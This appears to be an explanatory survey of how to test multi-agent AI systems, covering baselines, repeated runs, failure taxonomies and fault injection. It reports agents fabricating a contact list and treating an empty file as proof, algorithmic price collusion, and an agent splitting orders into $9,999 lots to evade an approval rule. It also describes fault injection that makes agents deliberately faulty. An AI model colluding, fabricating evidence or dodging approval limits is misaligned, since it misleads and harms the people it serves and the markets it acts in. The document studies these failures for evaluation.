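# Evaluating multi-agent AI systems: robustness tests, coordination measures and the monitoring of emergent behaviour

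## Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Multi-agent evaluation is the testing and monitoring of AI agents as a group. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as searching the web, running code, editing files or sending messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another, for example when they send each other messages or write to the same folder.

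Most safety work still examines one model at a time. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls current safety methods "pointwise" because they govern how one instance of a model responds to one input. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues likewise objected that developers build and test their systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact.

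### A team of four

Suppose a software team consists of four agents. A planner splits a request in two and sends one half to each of two coders, and a checker approves or rejects both pieces of code. The team's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Here, the planner can message the coders and the coders can message the checker, but the coders can't message each other. A run is one complete execution of the system on one task, from the request to the graded result. A trace is the time-stamped record of the messages, tool calls and file operations in a run.

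Suppose the owner has tested each of the four agents alone and all did well. The planner wrote sensible plans, the coders solved their programming exercises, and the checker found the bugs the owner had planted. Now an online shop wants loyalty discounts. The planner tells coder A to write a function that looks up a customer's discount, and tells coder B to write the checkout step that applies it. The plan doesn't specify whether the discount is a fraction or a percentage. Coder A's function returns 0.15 for a 15 per cent discount, but coder B's code treats that number as a percentage and divides it by 100. The customer should pay $170 on a $200 order but pays $199.70.

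Coder A ran its function and got 0.15, which is correct. Coder B ran the checkout with an input of 15 and got $170, which is also correct. The checker sees that both files pass their tests and approves them. This is a silent failure, a run that ends in a wrong result without a crash or any other error signal. The planner did not specify the unit, but a single programmer with the same plan would probably have used one unit in both halves without thinking about it. The omission caused an error only because two agents had to fill the same gap separately.

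A better checker would run the two pieces together, which would catch this bug but not every other one. Suppose the plan also leaves open whether the discount covers the delivery charge. If coder B and the checker run on the same model, they are likely to fill that gap the same way, so the checker's approval would be very little evidence that the code is correct. Using different models only partly solves this problem. Kim and colleagues, whose work Reid and colleagues cite, compared over 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

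The team can also fail when both coders fix the same mismatch. Suppose the checker notices the $199.70 and tells both coders that the units do not match. Coder A changes its function to return 15, coder B changes its code to treat the number as a fraction, and the shop now charges 200 × (1 − 15), or minus $2,800. The checker complains again, both coders change back, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out, even though each correction was reasonable given the message that prompted it.

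### From the example to the evidence

The discount example is invented, but its parts resemble failures seen in experiments. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Reid and colleagues also cite a count in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination, such as an agent withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.

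Errors can also build up when no single agent does badly. Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and then had GPT-3.5 rewrite every article repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The models are old and the numbers would surely differ today, but a loss that looks tolerable in a test of one rewrite can still become intolerable after eight.

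Another case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four of them, not all running on the same model, were organising an event. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people, and when it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, while humans repeatedly told them that there was no such list. Inventing a fact is a common fault in single agents, and many tests look for it, but those tests would not have shown one agent creating a file for another's invented list and agents then treating that file as evidence.

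*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), states that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Franco and Gershenson (2026) make a mathematical version of this argument in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They define an agent as unsafe if it ever asks its computer to run a program from some dangerous class, and argue that agents which are provably safe alone can still behave unsafely in a group. If they are right, no general rule lets evaluators conclude that a group is safe because each agent in it passed its tests. But their result concerns what is possible, and does not estimate how often real teams of safe agents behave unsafely.

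Not every failure in a team of agents is caused by their interaction, though. A coding agent that writes buggy code alone will also do so in a team. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can easily mistake a multi-agent setting for evidence of a multi-agent effect. They also audited 44 evaluations and benchmarks, and they list isolating interaction effects as an open problem. The obvious remedy is a single-agent baseline, the result of one agent with the same task, information and computing budget as the team. In the discount example, this comparison would be much stronger evidence than the wrong price that the division of labour was at fault.

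### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of agent groups into three modes, based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. The discount bug is an example. The survey's own demonstration used two copies of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on different driving rules. One learned American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The experimenters made the rules incompatible on purpose, so the second figure does not predict failure rates on real roads. But the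 result shows that two agents that would each presumably pass a driving test under their own rules can block an emergency vehicle when they drive together.

In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when cooperation would have benefited them. The definition is broader than the everyday one and covers any outcome, such as overfishing, that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another, in a setting where their interests partly overlap. In GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues that the survey describes, groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and each agent decides how much to take. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

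Collusion is cooperation that the people responsible for a system do not want, usually at somebody else's expense. From 2017 many German petrol stations adopted software that set prices by itself from data such as past prices, competitors and the weather. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets that were not monopolies. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. The evidence is circumstantial, in that it consists of margins and not of any message from one program to another, but this kind of collusion needs no messages. Nor did it need language models. (It is also a case where "the people responsible" has to mean whoever looks after the market, since the station owners had little to complain about.)

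The distinction affects how long a test stays useful. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, because these problems come from agents' incentives, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively.

### Governed and open settings

In a governed setting, one organisation configures and deploys every agent. In an open setting, the agents belong to many owners, and no one is in charge of them all. Reid and colleagues extend the analysis beyond a single organisation in their 2026 report and place a middle tier between these two, where several organisations run agents under shared rules, as in a marketplace.

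Even in a governed system, agents with the same owner can still conflict if nobody has reconciled their targets. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, whose worked examples are all hypothetical, describes a retailer with one agent that keeps the shelves full and another that limits the cash tied up in stock. When the first agent orders more, the second delays the orders. The first then marks everything as critical, and the second responds by requiring approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into lots of $9,999. Both agents do well on their own measures, but the company loses money.

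The main risks depend on the system's topology. When one orchestrator assigns all the work, its mistakes affect every agent, and the agents below it generally cannot see enough of the task to object. In a loose swarm where all the agents talk to each other, Reid and colleagues worry more about groupthink. Agents that each manage a department for months are the most likely to end up like the two agents at the retailer.

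Ownership determines which tests and monitors are possible. The owner of a governed system can assemble the whole team in a sandbox, cut a link, corrupt a message, swap one model for another, repeat the run and read a single trace of everything. When a second organisation is involved, each side keeps its own logs and cannot look inside the other's agents, so both must agree to any joint test. A fully open setting has no complete system to assemble, but a tester can try an agent against a sample of likely partners, simulate a population, or watch from outside.

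A single-agent system can become a multi-agent one without anybody deciding that it should. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose service agent was built for human customers. When a customer sends their own agent, the system gains a member that the company never configured. For now this is mostly a future concern. Their consultations with industry up to mid-2026 found that organisations seldom connected agents to one another on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start parallel worker agents. Much of the evidence on agent groups therefore comes from laboratories and simulations rather than ordinary business use.

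### Three questions, and the limits of testing

Robustness tests check whether the system still works when something breaks or it comes under attack. In fault injection, a tester deliberately causes such a problem, for example by deleting the planner's message to coder B or replacing it with a malicious one, and sees whether the team recovers, stops, or carries on to a wrong result.

Coordination measures assess whether agents work together and what resources this takes. If four agents send forty messages and only match the result of one agent, they have coordinated in a sense, but their owner has paid for the extra work without getting a better result.

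Monitoring for emergent behaviour means looking for patterns that no designer gave to any agent and that do not appear when the agents run alone (the statistical definitions come later). It has to be done separately because a group can score well on robustness and coordination while its emergent behaviour is harmful. For example, a price cartel that survives the loss of a member and needs no messages would score very well on both.

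None of this gives full coverage. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing*, an entry in an online collection of testing techniques, lists six limits. The possible interactions multiply so fast that only small numbers of agents can be tested comprehensively. Four agents form 11 groups of two or more, and ten agents form 1,013, even without counting the different orders in which they might send messages. Emergent behaviour may appear only in scenarios that testers find hard to anticipate. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, scales badly once agents learn and change their behaviour. Test environments may leave out the delays and breakdowns of real use. Realistic simulations take a lot of computing power and expert knowledge to build. The Institute considers monitoring after release essential, but it is difficult because agents may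 interact in ways that never came up in the tests.

Randomness further increases the number of test runs needed. As Reid and colleagues point out, two runs of the same system from an identical starting state can end differently, so a tester has to repeat each scenario before the result means much.

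## Designing a test: baselines, repeated runs and tracing failures

A sound test begins with a fixed configuration, because repeating a run only helps if the system stays the same. The tester then chooses a baseline, repeats the runs, grades the results and traces the failures to their causes.

### Fixing the configuration

Richard, Frase and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). For repeated runs, they suggest using the same model version, configuration, tools and initial agent memory each time. Memory is easy to overlook. If the checker in the discount team keeps notes between runs, it may have learned to look for mismatched units by the tenth run, so the ten runs would no longer test the same team.

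The tester also has to record the configuration. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) ask for enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the result, including the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. For teams of agents, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) adds the agents' roles, every point where one agent starts or dismisses another, and the number of messages, tool calls and tokens (the word fragments providers use to meter usage).

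Some methods design the team automatically and may produce a different one each time. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) therefore reports three independent rounds of training and testing for each setting. Repeated runs of one finished team would have measured only one of the topologies that the method might produce.

A system's architecture can matter more than the choice of model. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a suite that runs multi-agent systems and records what they do, tested three architectures on the same tasks. CRAG, which specialises in looking things up, got 70.6% right at a median cost of $0.0010 per task. Plan-and-Execute, which splits a task into milestones and revises its plan as it goes, got 48.3% right at $0.0126. Changing the underlying model had no such consistent effect. The evidence is limited to three architectures and a handful of small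 models from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks may have suited CRAG. Still, a score for GPT-5-mini in a multi-agent system means little unless the tester also reports the architecture.

### One agent with the same budget

A team of agents might solve 80% of the tasks on a programming benchmark when one agent built on the same model solves 60%. The team may have done better because it had more attempts, rather than because it divided the labour. If one agent solves a task half of the time, four copies that never exchange a message will produce at least one correct solution in 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, of cases. This assumes that their errors are independent and that something, such as automatic tests, picks out the correct solution. Copies of one model share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

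Zhang objects to the common practice of testing teams on benchmarks made for single agents. These benchmarks mostly report task success, which almost any system can improve by using more computation. Even so, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) began their study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, from the observation that teams often do barely better than single agents on popular benchmarks.

Differences in prompts can make the comparison misleading in the same way. Whoever builds the discount team has to write four role descriptions, and probably thinks hard about how to divide the work. If the single agent gets only a one-line request, the test mostly compares careful instructions with careless ones. The single agent should get the same advice in one prompt, along with the same tools and files.

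"The same budget" can mean the same number of tokens or the same amount of time, and the choice can change the result. Four agents working in parallel might use three times as many tokens as one agent and finish in half the time, so matching tokens may favor the single agent, while a deadline may favor the team. Either is valid, but the tester has to say which one was used. It also helps to run two baselines. The first, one agent with the whole budget, shows whether the owner needs a team at all. The second uses several agents that share the budget but work separately, with the same method for choosing among their answers, and shows whether the team's messages contributed anything. If the team beats the single agent but only equals the separate agents, it has benefited from extra attempts.

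### Measuring more than success

Zhang proposes four dimensions for judging whether a benchmark measures coordination: task success, parallel efficiency, collaboration quality and protocol overhead. Most of the measures are simple ratios that a tester can compute from the trace, as in this table with invented numbers for the discount team.

| Dimension | Measure | Discount team |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | tasks solved ÷ tasks set | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
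| Parallel efficiency | time when working one step after another ÷ the team's time | 10 min ÷ 4 min = 2.5 |
| Parallel efficiency | task-relevant actions ÷ all actions by the agents | 45 ÷ 60 = 75% |
| Collaboration quality | duplicate messages ÷ all messages | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |
| Protocol overhead | tokens spent on organising ÷ all tokens | 30,000 ÷ 100,000 = 30% |
| Protocol overhead | later corrupted events ÷ the initial corrupted event | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |

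The last ratio measures how far one error spreads. If the planner's missing unit corrupts both coders' files and the checker's verdict, the ratio is 3.

The ratios are partly subjective, since somebody has to decide which actions were relevant and which messages were duplicates. Duplicates can also be useful. A coder that repeats "0.15, as a fraction" back to the planner has sent a redundant message, but that message might have prevented the shop's wrong price. Collaboration quality is the hardest of the four to quantify. Zhang also lists consensus quality and debate diversity under it, but gives no formula for either.

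Zhang found no open benchmark that covered all four dimensions in a curated pool of 84 works up to May 2026. Well-known benchmarks such as SWE-Bench (programming) and WebArena (tasks on websites) reported only success. Zhang selected the works alone and does not claim that the pool is complete.

### How many runs

Runs differ even when the configuration is fixed. Ma and colleagues ran each of 12 systems at least 20 times and compared the runs in pairs, using two measures. Jaccard similarity is the number of links between agents that appear in both runs, divided by the number that appear in either. Order similarity is the length of the longest series of calls that occurs in the same order in both runs, divided by the length of the longer run. Suppose the planner briefs coder A first in one run and coder B first in the next, and the coders finish in the order in which they started. The Jaccard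 similarity is 1, but the longest series in the same order contains only two of the four calls, so the order similarity is 0.5.

The averages over all 12 systems were 0.86 for the links and 0.65 for the order. Mostly the same agents talked to each other each time, but the order varied more. The exception was a travel planner whose agents took turns in a fixed rotation, which scored 1 on both measures.

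Results also vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence of the success rate. If a team succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate is about 35% to 93%. The interval excludes any rate so low that 7 or more successes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and any rate so high that 7 or fewer would. With 70 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%. Comparing two systems takes even more runs. A tester needs about 290 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%.

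Few studies do anywhere near that many runs. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy in which the effects reported for seven out of ten recent coordination architectures were smaller than the variation between runs. The improvements may be real, but the published results aren't enough to establish that.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300 this is about 5%, so 300 runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. Twenty runs without a failure only rule out rates above about 14%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

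This arithmetic also helps to apply military testers' approach to emergent behaviour. Richard and colleagues don't treat such behaviour as a failure in itself, because a main reason for using a team is that its members can solve problems together flexibly. Following earlier work by Wojton, Porter and Dennis, they want testers to show that wanted emergent behaviour is reliable and that unwanted behaviour is unlikely. Testers can only measure this for behaviour that somebody thought to look for. Suppose the owner of the discount team hopes that the agents will agree on units without being told to, and fears that the two coders will keep reversing each other's fixes. If the agents agree on units in 70 of 100 runs, the owner can rely on this about 60% of the time. If the coders never get stuck in 300 runs, they might still do so in 1% of cases, or 100 times a year for a team that handles 10,000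 requests a year.

All of these intervals assume that the runs are independent and resemble the team's real work. The owner learns only about loyalty discounts from a hundred runs of the loyalty discount task. Spreading the runs over many tasks is usually better, with each task, rather than each run, treated as the unit when calculating the interval. An average can also hide a cluster of very poor results. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had a median accuracy of 71% but a mean of only 48%.

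### Too many teams to test

A result also applies only to the team that produced it, and many teams are possible. If four models are available to fill five interchangeable places, teams differ only in how many copies of each model they contain, which gives (5 + 4 − 1)! ÷ (5! × 3!) = 56 possible teams. If the places are distinct roles, such as planner and checker, there are 4⁵ = 1,024.

Combining the 56 mixes with three topologies and two sets of prompts gives 336 configurations. Running each configuration ten times on each of 50 tasks requires 168,000 runs. At 101.5 seconds per run, the median that Ma and colleagues measured for Plan-and-Execute, this would take about 197 days if run one after another.

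Richard and colleagues suggest combinatorial interaction testing, a software engineering method that covers every pair (or triple) of choices instead of every full combination. With five roles and four models, full coverage takes 1,024 teams, while 16 well-chosen teams are enough to try every pair of models in every pair of roles at least once. These 16 would catch a problem that arises whenever coder B and the checker run on the same model, but could miss one that also depends on which model is the planner.

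The method assumes that most failures come from only a few factors at a time. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has validated this for systems of agents, and that the evidence is thinnest for topology and coordination, the factors that matter most here. The owner of one team of agents has an easier task than a researcher seeking a general law, because the owner can test that team thoroughly and retest it when a model or role changes.

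### Grading and model judges

Some results are easy to grade. Someone testing the discount team can put a $200 order through the checkout and see whether the total is $170. A marketing plan or a research summary has no such number to check, and human grading is slow and expensive, so many testers use another language model, called a "judge", to grade this kind of work.

Grading matters because failed runs often look like successful ones. About 75% of the failures that Ma and colleagues recorded were silent, mostly incomplete answers and wrong facts. Crashes and timeouts together made up about 8%. These shares depend on grading by GPT-4o-mini, which had access to information from the run while it was happening.

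Ma and colleagues then gave three other judges only the final response and the correct answer, and the verdicts changed. These judges struggled to recognise timeouts and crashes. In one kind of failure, an agent found the right answer but another kept rejecting it until time ran out. A judge that sees the right answer in the text may pass such a run, even though the user never received a result.

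Judges also disagreed about what had gone wrong. In one run, the system apologised and explained that its tools could not find a politician's country. One judge called this an empty answer, and another called it a wrong fact. This kind of disagreement does not affect a simple success rate, but it can change the result of a study that counts types of failure.

A judge may also share the blind spots of the agents it grades, as a checker inside the team may. A tester can reduce the problem by using automatic checks wherever they exist, giving the judge the trace and the error signals, and having people grade a sample and reporting how often the judge agrees with them. Raza and colleagues hold that a measurement must be stable across raters to be trusted, and they put a confidence interval on every score. An interval that covers only the variation between runs would not reveal errors the judge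 makes every time.

### Fourteen ways to fail

Once the tester knows which runs failed, the next task is to describe how they failed. The most common vocabulary for this is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues developed at Berkeley. They used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences, to build the categories from what they found in traces rather than from a list of expected failures. According to the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the taxonomy is based on a close analysis of 150 traces, and the full dataset has more than 1,600 from seven frameworks. Six experts took part in the annotation, and Cemri and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement between annotators and 0 means no more than chance.

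The fourteen failure modes fall into three groups. The descriptions below partly follow *LumiMAS* (2025) and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the taxonomy to their own systems.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores explicit instructions or limits |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role |
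| System design | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses earlier context |
| System design | Unawareness of termination conditions | An agent does not know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts and loses its context |
| Misalignment between agents | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds although something is ambiguous |
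| Misalignment between agents | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task |
| Misalignment between agents | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something that others need |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another contributed |
| Misalignment between agents | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another |
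| Task verification | Premature termination | The run stops before the task is complete |
| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong result |

The discount bug fits at least two of these. The coders didn't ask which unit the plan meant, and the checker never ran the two files together. Such labels are more useful to the owner than a success rate alone, because they suggest different repairs. For this reason, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later worked with IBM researchers to label traces from ITBench, a benchmark of computer maintenance tasks.

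The frequency of each type is less certain. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives shares of 41.77% for the first group, 36.94% for the second and 21.30% for the third, but these come from an early version of the paper. *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because the numbers changed between revisions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled the traces behind the later totals, so the weaknesses of model judges apply to those totals too.

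The taxonomy also reflects the systems it came from, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep their own private context. The MAST modes for step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset don't apply to such teams, and MAST doesn't cover some of the failures they do have. The fit can be loose even in ordinary teams. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a run in which agents estimating a probability drifted towards the midpoint of their views, which no single MAST mode describes well. The taxonomy still works as a checklist, for instance for deciding which faults to inject.

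### Which agent, and at which step

To repair a team, its owner also needs to know where the failure began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's mistake as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failed run into a success. Everything before the mistake stays unchanged, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

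In the discount run, the planner, either coder or the checker could have prevented the wrong price by acting correctly. If all four omissions count as mistakes, the rule attributes the failure to the planner because it acted first. That is a reasonable convention, but the best fix may be to change another agent, such as the checker.

The researchers collected failed runs from 127 systems, most of them teams that an algorithm had assembled for a particular question. Three experts then spent about 84 hours in total identifying the responsible agent and step in 184 cases. Before discussing their labels, they were unsure of between 15% and 30% of them. They worked from the logs, and the procedure did not include rerunning the system with the suspected step corrected, so the "correct" answers are careful judgments about what would have happened.

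Language models then tried to find the same agents and steps in three ways. One method gave the model the whole log. Another showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake. In the third, the model picked the half of the log that contained the error, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step. In Magentic-One, a mature, hand-designed team of five agents, the best method found the right step in only 8.77% of cases. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not good enough for practical use either. Newer models may well do better, but the test was easier than real use in one respect, because every log came from a run that had failed.

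A tester who controls the system can replay a run with one thing changed, as well as read its log. Richard and colleagues describe tools that allow this by saving every model response and tool output during the run. The tester could then correct the planner's message and see whether the price comes out right. But once the message changes, the saved responses no longer fit what follows, so the later agents have to run live. Their responses vary randomly, so one success after the correction could be luck. The tester should restart the run from that step many times with the correction and as many times without it, and compare the success rates.

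## Testing with ordinary faults: lost messages and broken agents

In fault injection, the tester starts with a working team rather than a failed run, and deliberately disrupts a message, a tool or an agent. Engineers have tested hardware and computer networks this way for decades, because many serious faults are too rare to wait for. The faults can imitate attacks or accidents, such as a lost message or a careless agent. Accidents are the simpler case because nobody is trying to hide them. Raza and colleagues score accidents under robustness and attacks under safety.

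### How a fault injection test works

Suppose the owner of the discount team wants to know what happens when coder A's finished function never reaches the checker. The test has five steps.

1. Choose a boundary, a point where something passes from one part of the system to another. Here it is the handoff from coder A to the checker.
2. Alter or drop what crosses it. A small program called an interceptor takes the message after coder A has sent it and before the checker reads it. The interceptor can delete, delay, shorten, repeat or rewrite the message, while the agents' prompts and models stay the same.
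3. Confirm that the fault arrived. If the planner crashes first, coder A never sends anything, and the run reveals nothing about lost messages.
4. Follow the effects through the trace. The checker may ask for the file again, wait until time runs out, or approve the checkout without it.
5. Compare the result with clean runs. In these, messages pass through the same interceptor unchanged, so any delay or bug in the interceptor affects both sides of the comparison.

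### Losing and damaging messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times to study faults in communication. They used 100 tasks from five settings: an online shop, a shop's administration pages, a Reddit-style forum, software repair and office work. They tested each of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) in three topologies.

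| Topology | Who sends messages to whom |
|---|---|
| Sequential | planner → worker → verifier → decision agent |
| Flat | the same chain, plus a direct link from the worker to the decision agent |
| Hierarchical | supervisor → worker → supervisor |

Zhou and colleagues introduced the faults at three boundaries: action requests, which tell an agent or tool to do something; observations, which return the output of a website or tool; and evidence handoffs, which pass the worker's findings to the agent that checks them or decides. In the discount team, these would be the planner's instruction, the output of coder A's tests, and the finished file sent to the checker. The researchers left the first message of each run intact because losing it might stop the team from starting.

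The main experiment had seven conditions. One had no fault, and in another the action request was lost. In the other five, the evidence handoff was lost, late, incomplete, altered, or replaced by an out-of-date message. Three repetitions of every combination came to 7 × 100 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 18,900 runs. The rest of the 29,000 runs came from further experiments on observations, network trouble and repairs.

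Of the 16,200 runs with a planned fault, 318 ended before the fault occurred. The team failed in 80.2% of the remaining 15,882.

The figure of four runs in five only covers faults that had already reached an agent, so it doesn't measure how often a bad network connection ruins a run. In 3,600 other runs, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network itself, and in 36.0% of them the agents showed none of the symptoms the experimenters were tracking. Damaged data packets mostly had no visible effect, presumably because network software detects them and sends them again. A fixed delay showed up as a late message in 58.3% of cases and as a timeout in 41.7%. Disturbing only the network therefore partly tests the network software, while changing whole messages tests the agents more directly.

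### Why the flat teams survived

Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Teams would have failed some of these tasks even without a fault, so Zhou and colleagues also separately analyzed the faulty runs whose matching clean run had succeeded. In these runs, sequential and hierarchical teams failed about 97% of the time with every model, while flat teams failed 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

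The flat teams did better because the worker also sent its evidence directly to the decision agent, which still had that evidence when the worker's message to the verifier was lost. Switching from a sequential to a flat team raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points when this message was lost and by 42.3 points when the evidence was altered. The gain was below one point when the fault affected a request or an observation, before the worker had any evidence to send.

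The 53.0% figure depends heavily on which faults the experimenters chose. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence handoff, where the flat team had a spare route. If more of the faults had been lost requests, the three topologies' results would have been more similar.

The timing of the loss also matters. The table shows the DeepSeek teams' success rates on the shop administration tasks when one message was lost, counting only tasks they had solved in the clean run.

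| Topology | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker consults the shop's pages repeatedly, so it often gets a second chance to see what it missed. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost observation, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The worker had finished browsing by the time of the evidence handoff, and no run recovered from a loss at that point without a second route. On the forum, software and office tasks, the agents never went back for lost information, and every team that lost a request or an observation failed.

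Changing the model helped much less than changing the topology. Among the 1,408 cases shared by all the models and topologies, changing the model fixed between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while changing to the flat topology fixed between 19.3% and 27.0%. The comparison covers only three models, two of them fairly small. A stronger model might request the missing evidence, but this would help only if the topology gave it a way to get that evidence.

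### Silent failures

A lost message is often easy to notice because an agent is waiting for it. An incomplete message is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. Suppose coder A's file reaches the checker without the comment that gives the unit of the discount. The file opens and the code runs, so the checker has no obvious reason to stop.

Zhou and colleagues counted a failure as silent if the team had neither rejected the message nor stopped after the fault. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share varied widely with the type of fault.

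| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Evidence with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence with altered content | 26.3% |
| Out-of-date evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

The overall figure is a poor guide to real use, because the experimenters decided how often each fault occurred. It is also much lower than the roughly 75% that Ma and colleagues reported for failures that arose on their own, which were mostly incomplete answers and wrong facts. If most real failures are like these, tests that only delete and delay messages will miss the more common problem.

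The grading rule also affects the failure count. In one forum run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team's final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support it. This rule makes sense when somebody has to audit the answer, but a user who only wanted the answer would not have noticed a problem.

The spare link mostly prevented failures that an owner would have noticed anyway, and did little to reduce silent ones. Among runs with complete records, 94.6% of sequential runs and 32.1% of flat runs failed, but the share of all runs that failed silently was similar, at 17.6% and 16.6%. Just over half of the failures in flat teams were silent.

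The most harmful fault also depended on the task. In flat teams, altered evidence caused failure in 99.6% of runs on the shopping tasks but only 3.1% on the software tasks. Missing parts caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software runs. These differences are partly due to grading, since the software tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision.

### Broken agents instead of broken messages

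In an older experiment, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent unreliable in two ways and left the connections between agents intact. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's role description so that the agent keeps its job but makes errors that are hard to spot. AutoInject rewrites the agent's messages, by default replacing 20% of the lines or sentences in each message with wrong ones. AutoInject gives the tester more control, because an agent told to make mistakes doesn't always make them.

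Huang and colleagues tested six existing systems, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts. Hierarchical teams were the most resilient, with an average performance drop of 5.5%, compared with 10.5% for flat teams and 23.7% for linear teams. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, but still ranks them first. Each team structure had only two systems, which also differed in their roles and number of agents, so those differences may partly explain the ranking.

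This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose hierarchical teams did as badly as their sequential ones. Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups use "hierarchical" for different structures. The hierarchical team in *When Messages Go Wrong* is one supervisor with one worker. In the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, several agents work on the same problem, and a judge or critic sees more than one version of the answer. In their flat teams, agents talk in both directions, but there is no alternative route for evidence.

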